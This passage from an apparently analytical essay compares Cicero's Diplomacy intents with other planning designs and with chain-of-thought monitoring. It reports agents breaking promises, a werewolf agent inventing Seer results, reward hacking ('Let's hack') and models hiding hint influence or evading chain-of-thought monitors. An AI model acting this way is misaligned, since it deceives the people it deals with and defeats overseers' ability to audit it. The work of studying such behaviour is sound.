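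Cicero's intents avoid this problem because they are part of the dialogue model's input. But Rudin is writing about much simpler models. One of her examples uses three rules about age and past crimes, which a judge could apply by hand, and predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Cicero has a single readable step, the intent, with large neural networks before and after it. How much the intent reveals depends on whether it causes the message, covers the message's content, is still the plan when Cicero submits its orders, and includes the reasons for the plan.

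### Whether the intent causes the message

In general, it does. Changing the plan changed Cicero's messages, and the expert ratings showed that intents made messages fit the plan more often.

It is harder to show that an intent caused a particular message, because the conversation may already contain the same moves. In the hypothetical example where Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea, the request matches the intent. But the dialogue model's input also contains an earlier message in which Turkey tells Austria, "my moves are AEG - ION", so the model could have taken the move from there.

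Anyone who has the dialogue model can test this by changing the intent and keeping the rest of the input fixed. Let y be the message, x the rest of the input, z the logged intent, and z′ an intent with a different order for the fleet. The test calculates

log₂ [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x, z′)].

In an invented example, if the message has a probability of 0.008 with the logged intent and 0.001 with the other one, the result is log₂ 8 = 3, so the message is eight times as likely with the logged order. A result near zero would mean that the order barely affected the message's probability. The replacement has to be a plan that people might plausibly discuss, because the dialogue model is less reliable with unfamiliar intents. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report a test like this for individual messages.

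Even a high result explains only why the dialogue model wrote the message. Cicero may have sent it partly because the filters had dropped several other messages.

### Content that doesn't come from the intent

The dialogue model also received the board, the recent orders and all of Cicero's conversations, any of which could shape a message. For the opening message of a game, which had no earlier conversation to draw on, Meta added two messages by Diplomacy experts to the input, as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In one, Austria tells Turkey that an alliance between them is "extremely underrated". In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages written with this help 73% of the time. The intent still supplied the moves, but the friendly tone came largely from the experts' messages, which do not appear in the intent.

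Some of the content in Cicero's messages came from patterns in the training data. Bakhtin and colleagues noticed that Cicero overused "he" for other players. In the human messages, 75% of the pronouns they counted were masculine and 1% were feminine. Justifications, small talk and claims about what a third player said can also get into a message without coming from the intent.

Researchers have studied a similar problem in concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks with a readable step in the middle. A model that identifies birds, for example, first estimates concepts such as "black wings" and "medium-sized", then predicts the species from these estimates. A user can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes this as a test of whether the model uses its concepts correctly.

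The readable step often carries more information than its labels suggest. The estimates are usually decimals, and a value of 0.63 for "black wings" can reflect other things about the picture besides the colour of the wings. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that this happens even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task, and that it gets worse as the number of random concepts grows. Researchers call it leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

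I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the value to be predicted, c is the concepts as yes-or-no values, ĉ is the same concepts as decimals, and H is the remaining uncertainty about y. The formula gives how much the decimals reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the yes-or-no values.

Cicero's intents can't leak in this way because they are plain text. An order is either in the list or not, and the dialogue model receives the same list that an auditor finds in the log. But the dialogue model also receives the original information alongside the intent, which is a more obvious leak. Some concept models have a similar side channel, through which information from the picture can reach the final prediction without going through the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) finds that side channels can make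 these models about as accurate as opaque networks, but somewhat less interpretable. To measure the loss of interpretability, it adds a "bottleneck mode" in which predictions depend only on the concepts.

The equivalent for Cicero would be a dialogue model that received the intent and nothing else. Comparing it with the full model would give an estimate of

I(Y; X | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z),

which is how much the rest of the input, X, helps to predict the message, Y, once the intent, Z, is known. Bakhtin and colleagues tested a dialogue model without intents, but not one with intents alone, so their results don't provide this figure.

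Cicero's messages probably depend on a lot of information outside the intent, and they have to if Cicero is to hold a conversation. An intent doesn't contain the question that France has just asked, so a model with only the intent couldn't answer it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats this kind of leakage as harmful to interpretability and to a user's ability to intervene. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the set of concepts is incomplete. For instance, a classifier with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales gets through some other way. On this view, leakage can be harmless if developers also train the model to predict well when someone sets all the concepts to their correct values.

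Cicero's dialogue model learned to write from labelled intents, and the expert ratings suggest that the planner kept a good deal of control over the messages, even though the conversation also influenced them. Much of what the intent doesn't determine, such as a greeting, doesn't weaken that control. The risk of a message departing from the plan is greatest when the conversation and the intent disagree. Suppose Cicero has promised France support three times and the planner then switches to an attack on Belgium. The conversation makes a fourth promise likely, and the new intent is the main part of the input that makes it less likely. The messages that most need checking are therefore those Cicero sent just after a change of plan.

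### How long an intent remains the plan

When a turn ends, Cicero submits its own part of the latest intent, so the last entry in the log always matches its orders, but the intent behind an earlier message may be out of date by then.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives some idea of how often other players' messages changed Cicero's orders. The researchers took Cicero's initial plans from its logs, and counted a player as persuaded if someone suggested a move that wasn't in the player's initial plan and the player then ordered it. People succeeded in 8.6% of their attempts to persuade Cicero, compared with 21.1% of attempts to persuade one another. Some of these successes may be coincidences, since a player can switch to a suggested move for unrelated reasons. The percentages are also shares of persuasion attempts, so they don't show what share of Cicero's promises went out of date.

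### What Cicero planned, but not why

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes interpretable models as ones that "provide the reasoning process for each prediction". Intents don't meet that standard, because an order such as NTH - DEN, which sends the fleet in the North Sea to Denmark, has no reason attached.

Rudin makes a related complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to a network's answer. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" look essentially the same for a single picture. The maps don't show how the network uses the parts they highlight.

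The planner's other records come closer to giving a reason. They include the predicted probability of each opponent's actions, the expected score of each of Cicero's options, and the penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make. In an invented example, an auditor might find that moving to Denmark had an expected score of 0.215 and supporting France had 0.200, while the penalty favoured the support by 0.007. Denmark then led by 0.008. The records could also show that this lead depended on a prediction that Germany would leave Denmark empty.

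The explanation stops there, because the planner looked only one step ahead before it used the value network. That network turns the resulting board into 89 rows of 224 numbers and passes them through ten blocks of calculations. Anyone running the program can print every number, but none has a label such as "threat to Kiel".

The later orders in an intent can mislead readers who use them to fill this gap. Suppose the intent has the fleet moving on from Denmark to Kiel next spring. The planner chose Denmark first, and the imitation intent model then added the move to Kiel as a likely continuation. The attack on Kiel therefore played no part in the choice of Denmark, though a reader might take it to be the reason.

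### Auditing a broken promise

An invented exchange shows what each kind of record adds. Cicero is playing England in a five-minute turn, and a German army is in Holland. At 0:45, Germany tells Cicero that Denmark will be empty this turn. At 1:10, Cicero writes to France, "I'll support you into Holland. Germany told me he won't defend it." France orders its army from Belgium to Holland. At 3:30, Germany tells Cicero again that Denmark will be empty. Cicero sends France nothing more, and at the end of the turn it orders its fleet to Denmark. The German army holds Holland, and France's attack fails.

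An auditor with the transcript of all Cicero's conversations and the final orders can conclude that Cicero broke a commitment. If Germany never mentioned Holland, the auditor can also conclude that Cicero's claim about Germany was false. The intent wouldn't help the auditor check that claim, because it contains no German orders.

The transcript can't show whether Cicero was planning to support France at 1:10, because at least three sets of logs would be consistent with it. For each set, the table gives the fleet's order in the intent behind the promise and its order on the separate machine that kept Cicero's orders up to date.

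| What happened | Intent behind the promise | Current orders at 1:10 | Current orders at 3:40 | Submitted orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan changed later | NTH S BEL - HOL | NTH S BEL - HOL | NTH - DEN | NTH - DEN |
| The promise used an outdated plan | NTH S BEL - HOL | NTH - DEN | NTH - DEN | NTH - DEN |
| The wording departed from the plan | NTH - DEN | NTH - DEN | NTH - DEN | NTH - DEN |

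An auditor can use the intent at sending time to check whether the wording departed from the plan given to the dialogue model. If the intent contains NTH - DEN, the model promised support even though its input had the fleet moving to Denmark, and the correspondence filter missed the contradiction. If it contains NTH S BEL - HOL, the promise matched the intent, but the auditor still can't tell whether Cicero had already dropped that plan elsewhere.

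The full sequence of intents and orders settles this. If the orders machine had already switched to Denmark by 1:10, Cicero promised something it no longer planned to do, even though the dialogue model followed its input. If the switch came at 3:40, the promise matched the plan at the time, and Cicero then had 80 seconds to warn France. Each case calls for a different repair. Developers could improve the filter for wording that departs from the plan, check each message against the current orders before sending it, or make Cicero write to an ally whenever it drops a promise.

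The plan changed ten seconds after Germany's second message, which suggests that the message caused the change but doesn't prove it. The planner samples some of the actions it considers, so it may choose differently on two runs with the same conversation. To check, the auditor could run the planner many times with and without that message and compare how often it chooses Denmark.

### Who can read the logs

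The person playing France can't carry out this audit. They can see their own conversation with England and, once the turn is over, everyone's orders. They could ask Germany about the claim that Holland would be undefended, but Germany might lie.

Anyone who runs Cicero can read its intents. At first this meant Meta, and later also outside researchers, once the code was released. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents over its 24 games. The players had to judge Cicero by its messages and moves, and they found it less open than the human players. They agreed that the humans had communicated transparently in 19 of 42 survey responses, and that the AI players had in only 7.

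Showing the intents to the players would have put Cicero at a disadvantage, since an opponent who knew its orders would know where to defend. The logs could have helped France only if someone with access had noticed the change of plan and warned France before the turn ended.

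## Whether the design works outside Diplomacy

The case for using Cicero's design outside Diplomacy rests on four assumptions: the agent's possible actions fit into a compact formal language, someone can label past messages with the actions they imply, a planner can choose sensibly among those actions, and a checker can compare each message with the plan behind it.

Diplomacy suits all four unusually well. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of legal actions per turn at between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴, but each action is only a short list of orders, and the rules fix what every order means. webDiplomacy had stored nearly 13 million messages alongside the orders players then submitted, which Meta could use to train a labelling model. The rules also determine the next board exactly, so Cicero's planner could try out moves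 and score the results with its value network. Because all orders become public at the end of each turn, the records also contain evidence of which orders tend to follow which messages, and Cicero's correspondence filter relied on this evidence.

### Bargaining over a price

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separated planning from wording four years before Cicero. The researchers hired people to play buyers and sellers of items advertised on Craigslist, a classified-ads site, and collected 6,682 conversations. A parser reduces each message to a "coarse dialogue act", one of fewer than ten intents, sometimes with a price. For example, "How about 150?" becomes propose(150). A manager chooses the agent's next act based on the acts so far. A generator then finds a sentence that a person wrote for the same kind of act and inserts the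 new price.

Labelling is easy here because a price is a number, so the parser needs only keywords and a few if-then rules. But the labels leave out a lot. In one example, the seller of a television listed at $275 turns down $150, suggests $245, and offers free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. The label is counter(245). The buyer asks for $225 with delivery, which becomes counter(225), and they make a deal. If the seller then refused to deliver, the labels would contain no record of the promise. The parser also labels the seller's answer about the television's condition simply as "inform", so a false claim that it has no scratches would get the same label as a true one. He and colleagues accept this limit, and their generator compensates by using the whole conversation.

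The paper doesn't report how often messages matched their intended dialogue acts. The generator only reuses sentences that the parser labeled with the intended act, so most mismatches would come from the parser's mistakes, and the paper doesn't report the parser's error rate either.

People tested the planning by bargaining with several versions of the agent and rating how human each one seemed. A buyer's utility is 1 at a private target price, a seller's is 1 at the listing price, and both are 0 halfway between the two prices. The buyer of the television had a target of $192, so paying $225 gave a utility of about 0.2.

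| Who bargained with the person | Human-likeness (1–5) | Utility | Talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
| Word-by-word agent, imitating people | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Act-based agent, imitating people | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Act-based agent with hand-written pricing rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Word-by-word agent, trained for utility | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
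| Act-based agent, trained for utility | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |

Training for utility damaged the word-by-word agent's language so badly that three sentences made up 81.6% of its messages. The act-based agent still wrote ordinary sentences, because training could change only which acts it chose. Cicero's dialogue model was protected in a similar way.

The act-based agent's strategy was poor, though. It learned to name a price and refuse to change it, and most people walked away. The utility figures seem to cover only completed deals. If each failed talk counts as −1, as it did in training, this agent averages 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56, while the one with hand-written rules averages about −0.08. He et al. blame the simulated partner used in training, which often gave in after a few refusals, whereas people got annoyed. A bargaining planner depends much more on its model of people than Cicero's planner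 did, because Diplomacy's rules determine the exact next board for any set of orders, but no rules determine how a buyer will react to a third refusal.

Later bargaining systems keep the same division but use large language models. *AgreeMate* (2024), a university course project, uses them in a decoupled design with coarse actions. *FishBargain* (2025) describes an assistant for sellers on an online flea market. A language model picks an act such as "propose", "counter" or "reject". The program also picks a persuasive technique at random, such as stressing the item's quality, and adds it to the instructions for writing the message. The technique is there to vary the wording and isn't part of any strategy.

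Other researchers let the model write freely and put the offer in a separate formal field. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) does this partly because earlier decoupled systems limited what agents could say. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does it in simulated supply-chain bargaining so that a program can check the contracts. The separate field makes the offer easy to verify but doesn't ensure that the message agrees with it.

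### Giving the plan as an instruction

Meta had to label millions of messages because its dialogue model learned from examples how to use an intent when writing a message. A language model that follows instructions can take the plan from its prompt, so it doesn't need labelled messages. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's PaLM 2 in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*. Pairs of agents scheduled meetings, traded fruit or debated a topic. A solver, an algorithm that looks for strategies neither side would gain by abandoning, chose a day to propose, a tone or a style of argument. The language model then wrote a message from instructions that included that choice.

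Unlike most of the researchers in this area, Gemp and colleagues measured whether the messages followed the plan. They gave each message m to a language model acting as a judge, and counted a success if the instructed option a was the one the judge found most likely, that is, if

a ∈ argmax_z P(z | m).

| Content of the plan | Model | Success by guessing | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of argument (logic, authority or emotion) | Smaller | 33% | 75% |
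| Style of argument | Larger | 33% | 47% |
| Tone (calm, assertive or submissive) | Larger | 33% | 43% |
| Day of the week | Larger | 14% | 26% |

The main article reports only the 75% figure, although the later experiments used the larger model. The success rate for the submissive tone was 17%, about half of what guessing would give.

A failure on tone could be the judge's mistake, since what sounds submissive is a matter of opinion. The judge is much less likely to be wrong about the day. In one failure, the plan was Wednesday but the message offered Sunday. In another, the message said the writer would be out of the office on the planned Wednesday, so the instruction may have conflicted with the player's private calendar.

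These rates look far worse than the 93% of Cicero's messages that experts found consistent with its plan, but the test was harder. Gemp and colleagues' judge had to recover the plan from the message, while Cicero's messages only had to avoid contradicting the plan. PaLM 2's results are also a poor guide to how well current models would follow an instruction to propose Thursday.

The solver's advice still improved results. In debates, which are scored 0 or 1, a player gained an average of 0.106 by switching to it from an uninformative instruction. In the other two tasks, the gain was just under 0.04. The advice can help despite the low success rates because the solver scores an instruction by the conversations that follow from it. "Use a submissive tone" can be the best instruction even when the resulting message doesn't sound submissive. A plan can therefore help an agent win even if it misleads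 anyone reading the logs about what the agent wrote.

### When talking is the move

In the party game Werewolf, players act mainly by talking. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with seven players, two of whom are secretly werewolves and try to eliminate someone each night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes a player out. One of the villagers, the Seer, can learn one player's role each night.

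Xu and colleagues built a "Cicero-like" agent as a comparison for their own. A trained policy picks one of 13 acts, such as "claim to be the Seer" or "do not reveal role", and a language model puts it into words. Their own agent has no fixed list of acts. Instead, a language model suggests several different things to say, a program groups the suggestions by meaning, and a game-solving algorithm learns which groups work best. The researchers then train the language model to prefer those groups and repeat the process, so new strategies can appear. At first, one of the werewolves' groups consisted of statements that gave away their own role. That group later disappeared, and another emerged in which they posed as the Seer and made up results.

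The Cicero-like agent won 44% overall against the finished agent, and two agents that relied only on prompts won 38%, over 100 games on each side. The finished agent scored 50% because it was playing itself. With so few games, gaps of six points are close to the limit of what chance could produce. The main article gives no figure for how often an agent's statements matched the chosen act or group.

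Diplomacy limited the orders Cicero could choose from, but its conversations were as open as any in Werewolf. Xu and colleagues' argument that Cicero did not face an unlimited range of actions therefore holds only for its orders. Its intents did not cover talk of long alliances or other players' motives. Cicero could still play Diplomacy well without planning such talk, but a Werewolf agent that plans only its votes leaves most of the game unplanned.

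When a promise matched Cicero's intent, Cicero was planning to keep it. The Cicero-like agent's messages could match its plan and still be lies, because a werewolf may plan to "claim to be the Seer". A match between message and plan would therefore no longer be evidence of sincerity. The log would still be useful, arguably more so than Cicero's, because it would record the deception explicitly.

*Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) comes closer to Cicero in its use of human data. Its separate "Thinker" module, developed from 18,800 human games, outputs both game actions and instructions for what a language model should say. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) points out that existing Werewolf agents decide what to say once they have a turn to speak, but not whether to speak. Staying silent can be a deliberate strategy, but if an agent produces an act only to guide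 a message, its acts can't record the choice to stay silent.

### Expressive plans and checkable plans

Making a plan more expressive, so that it determines more of the message, usually makes it less checkable. A program or a person can then decide less reliably whether the message, or the later action, agrees with the plan.

In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) returned to the negotiation over books, hats and balls, with an agent that picks one of 50 codes before it writes each message. They gave up readability, because nobody defines what the codes mean. Training assigns each human message the code that best predicts how the conversation continues, so different wordings of the same offer tend to share a code. This method needs neither a formal language nor labelled messages.

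The method worked well for planning. When the agent also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing, it averaged 7.45 points against people, who averaged 6.64 against one another. When the researchers trained only the part that chooses codes, the agent repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent trained the older way.

But to interpret a log entry such as "code 17" (an invented example), someone has to read a sample of messages written from that code and guess what they have in common. In a negotiation over two books, a hat and two balls, one code produced both "i would like the hat and 1 book" and an offer to give up the other book and both balls. These are the same deal, so the guess is easy. Yarats and Lewis give examples of this consistency but don't measure how often it holds. The codes are a useful control, but they have to be explained after the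 fact, unlike Cicero's intents.

Even a perfect explanation of the code would leave much of the message unexplained. A choice among K options carries at most log₂ K bits, so a choice among 50 codes carries at most 5.6 bits. Messages in this task average 7.6 tokens, according to He and colleagues, and Yarats and Lewis report a perplexity of 5.24, or about 2.4 bits per token. A typical message therefore contains roughly 18 bits, and the code can account for less than a third of them. The Cicero-like Werewolf agent's 13 acts carry at most 3.7 bits, and its statements are probably longer.

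The agents that Kramár and colleagues built for Diplomacy have the plans that are easiest to check, because they don't use English. Players i and j agree on a contract D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the sets of actions that each may take next turn. In a peace contract, for example, neither may attack the other's units or supply centers, or help anyone else attack them. Player j breaks the contract if its action aⱼ is not in Rⱼ. This resembles the test for broken commitments in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, but no program has to extract the promise from English first.

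A contract can also rule out some moves and leave the rest open. Cicero's intents could not do this because they were complete lists of orders. So a plan can sometimes express more without becoming harder to check. The contracts are very limited in other ways, since they cover one turn and two players and can't contain a reason, a question or a warning.

Agents that could make binding contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. When contracts weren't binding, agents that agreed to them and then broke them whenever that benefited them won two or three times as often as agents that kept them. Kramár and colleagues then made the other agents retaliate against anyone who broke a contract. An agent tuned to choose the best moment to betray six such opponents kept at least 99.7% of its contracts, and usually waited until late in the game to break one. The retaliation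 depended on the other players being able to check the contract, and Cicero's opponents could not check its intents.

A plan can also mix checkable and expressive parts. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, a simulated opponent first sets its action, price, sentiment and strategic cue. A language model then writes the message, with instructions to repeat the price exactly and add no new information. A simple text search can check the price. Checking the sentiment requires a judge, with the uncertainty that Gemp and colleagues ran into, and checking for new information requires comparing every claim with everything the opponent has already said. Adding a tone to the plan doesn't make the price harder to verify. Meta rejected richer intents partly because it couldn't label tone in old messages, but that matters less when the model can follow an instruction about tone.

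### Customer service and software work

None of these systems handles customer service, so the argument that the design would work there is based only on what the work involves. In an invented example, a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, and the agent's plan is REFUND(order 5521, $40). A company's software already needs fixed commands for refunds and replacements, and if the company keeps old chats alongside the commands its staff entered, it has something like webDiplomacy's records. Checking the agent's messages can be even easier than in Diplomacy, because the agent can issue the refund first and then write "I've refunded $40", which a program can compare with the payment record.

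Choosing the command is harder. The company knows what a refund costs but can't exactly simulate whether the customer will come back, and self-play between two copies of the agent wouldn't reveal it. Much of the conversation also falls outside any command. If the agent wrongly tells the customer that the policy doesn't allow a refund, the customer loses $40 even though the message matches the agent's plan, which contains no refund. To catch this error, a checker would have to compare the message with the policy as well as the plan.

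In open-ended software work, the actions are completely formal, since every command and edit is exact text, but they aren't compact. The only full description of a thousand-line edit is the edit itself, while a plan short enough to guide a message, such as "make the login page faster", is ordinary English that someone has to interpret. Programmers often write descriptions of their changes, so labelled examples exist, but these mostly describe finished work. A planner can run tests on a proposed change, but it can't narrow the possible programs to 35 candidates the way Cicero narrowed its moves, and a change can pass the tests without being what the user wanted.

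How well a checker would work depends on the claim. "I changed only the test files" is easy to compare with a list of changed files. Checking "This fixes the crash" requires running the program under the right conditions, and "this won't affect anything else" may be impossible to prove by testing. Plans would also go out of date quickly because the agent learns about the problem as it works, whereas Cicero's intents had to last only until the next movement turn.

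A restriction like those in the contracts of Kramár and colleagues seems to fit this work better than a complete plan. The agent could commit to editing only one folder, and a program could block any command that touches another, so nobody would need to predict the whole edit. The block would make that one promise reliable, but it wouldn't verify the agent's account of what its edits do.

### Whether language models still need a planner

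General language models can now bargain and write software without a separate planner, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* lets them play the full game without one too. If one model can both plan and write, building a formal language and a solver for every new task looks like wasted effort. The separate planner may even limit the agent, as a list of 13 acts probably would in Werewolf.

One reply is that language models are still weak strategists. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, 2026) gave negotiating models information about what the other side wanted. The models described these preferences accurately early in their written reasoning, but their deals didn't reliably improve. They conceded things the other side valued without consistently asking for something they themselves valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements.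 When the researchers required the models to state a trade before each offer, individual turns looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient.

This result shows room for improvement, but not that a separate planner would provide it. Cosentino and colleagues tested one controlled form of bargaining, and newer models may do better. The planner built by He and colleagues lost most of its deals with people because it had learned from an unrealistic partner. If the argument for a separate planner rests on strategic skill, it could therefore weaken with each new model, and it is already weak in tasks where nobody can simulate the other side well.

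The stronger reason to keep an explicit plan is that it gives a checker something definite to compare with the message. This is useful even when the planner doesn't improve the agent's results, though developers then have to decide how much performance they would give up for it. The plan also doesn't have to come from a game-theoretic solver. In *FishBargain*, a language model chooses the act from a short list with fixed definitions, so a program could still flag a message that offers a lower price when the chosen act was to reject.

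## Written reasoning in language models compared with Cicero's intents

Many language models now write out a plan before they answer or act, in text called a chain of thought. This looks like a more general form of Cicero's intent, because it needs no formal notation or labelled messages and can include the reasons and long-term aims that a list of orders leaves out. For example, a model playing England might write, "I'll promise France support into Holland to keep him friendly, then take Denmark."

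Cicero's intents came from a separate planner that also chose its moves, whereas a chain of thought comes from the same network whose behaviour it seems to explain. That network may then submit orders that contradict the text, or orders that agree with it but result from something not in the text.

### Why the text might be informative

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They focus on reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding the final answer. If the reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning, a model may write things there that training would discourage in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. Researchers have found phrases like "Let's hack" in the reasoning of models that exploited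 flaws in their tasks.

A model may also have to write out its reasoning to complete hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. An early layer can use a result from a late layer only if the model writes that result as a token and then reads it, so a long enough chain of steps has to go through the text. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks anyway, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable.

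Even on a hard task, a model's written reasoning may include only the harmless part of its reasoning. Training on results can also make the text drift from ordinary English, as happened with Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agents. Meta avoided this drift by never rewarding Cicero's dialogue model for winning. Developers of reasoning models can't easily do the same, since they improve the reasoning by rewarding its results.

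### Testing the text with planted hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the steps in the text match the process that produces the answer. Nobody can read that process directly, so researchers look for cases where the text is inconsistent with the model's behaviour.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If a model changes its answer to C when the hint appears, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity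 doesn't explain the omissions. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. In those cases, the share of reasoning texts that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

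These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints about the user's opinion, agreement between methods fell as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reasonable judges could classify a text such as "the user suggests C, but let me check" either way, because it mentions the hint without acknowledging that the hint decided the answer.

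Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in what they tell the user. Some of the gap could instead arise because final answers are short and the question didn't ask about hints. Either way, a person who sees only the answer learns much less than one who can read the reasoning.

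Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* finds unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. For instance, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. Reasoning models did better than other models on this test but still weren't entirely faithful.

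How much this matters depends on the task. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. A betrayal that involves three countries and two turns of preparation may be much harder to plan that way. As Korbak and colleagues point out, most faithfulness tests use simple questions and can't separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. Low scores on these tests therefore don't prove that a monitor would miss a complicated plan, but they do show that written reasoning with no bad motive in it is weak evidence that the model had none.

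### From faithfulness to monitorability

A model's written reasoning can leave out a lot and still be useful to a monitor if it usually mentions what the monitor is looking for. Researchers call this property monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes two parts of it, legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (roughly, whether the text contains the reasoning that matters).

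*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that takes account of how much a hint or other intervention really changed. Let X = 1 if the intervention is present, Y = 1 if the model passes the task, and Z = 1 if the monitor attributes the result to the intervention. Then

R = (E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0]) / E[Y | X = 1],

score = min(E[Z | X = 1, Y = 1] / R, 1).

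Suppose, as an invented example, that a model passes 80% of the time with a hint and 20% without it. A quarter of the passes with the hint would have happened anyway, and the monitor has no reason to flag those, so R = (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of the passes, its score is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. A monitor that flagged every pass would get a perfect score of 1, so readers also need a count of false alarms, as with Cicero's correspondence filter.

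Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

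Changes in architecture could reduce how much of their reasoning language models write down. A looped Transformer runs through the same layers several times, so it can do more steps of calculation before it has to write anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of the technique. They feared that other companies would copy it and go further, until the reasoning steps were completely opaque, though they weren't necessarily claiming that Astra's own reasoning had become harder to monitor. Cicero's intents didn't face this risk, because the planner had to pass a list of orders to a separate model, however it had arrived at them.

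### Diplomacy players with diaries

Language models now play Diplomacy while keeping private plans, which allows a closer comparison with Cicero. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the model fills in a diary entry after a round of messages. It summarises the negotiations, states an "intent" for the coming orders, rates each relationship from enemy to ally, and lists its goals. The program later includes the diary in the prompt for orders, and the model writes further reasoning before the orders.

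The diary can influence the orders but doesn't constrain them. The program rejects illegal or badly formatted orders, but it doesn't reject orders that contradict the intent. The entry also comes after the messages of its round. If a model promises France support and then writes that it will attack, the entry doesn't show whether the model was already planning to attack when it made the promise. Cicero's intents were more useful for this because they came before the messages.

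*Democratizing Diplomacy* measured how often models broke their promises, without using the diaries. Four models each played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in their messages, and another compared the promises with the orders that followed. By this count, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between.

| Kind of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of the four models |
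|---|---|
| Staying out of a conflict | 10.4% to 29.9% |
| Not attacking, or defending | 18.9% to 49.3% |
| Joining an attack | 59.8% to 78.1% |
| Supporting another unit | 65.8% to 76.0% |

The study takes this pattern as a sign that the models understand which promises would hurt them most to keep. Lack of skill could also explain much of the pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires a legal order that names the right move. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the orders in the study's benchmark games, and support orders were often invalid. Cicero's planner chose only among legal actions.

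The judges may have inflated the rates as well. Their instructions counted phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements, so a proposal that the other player turned down could be counted as a broken promise. In a check on 50 messages, three judges agreed moderately well (κ = 0.5), but all three were GPT-4o at different settings and could have shared the same mistakes. The rates also aren't comparable to Cicero's 0.76%, which was a share of all its messages to humans, most of which contained no promise.

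In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated 1,864 messages from Diplomacy games between language models, and for every model more than 98% matched the player's stated objectives. This finding need not contradict the earlier results, because a false promise can serve an objective. If Germany's objective is to take Burgundy, for example, telling France that Burgundy is safe would match it.

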